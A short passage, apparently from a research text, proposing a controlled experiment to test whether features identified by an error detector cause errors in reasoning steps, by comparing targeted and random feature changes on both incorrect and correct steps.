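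To test whether the features an error detector identifies cause errors, researchers could change those features in a large random sample of incorrect steps and, for comparison, change random features by the same amount. They would also need to make both changes in correct steps, to check whether the intervention repairs errors more often than it creates them.
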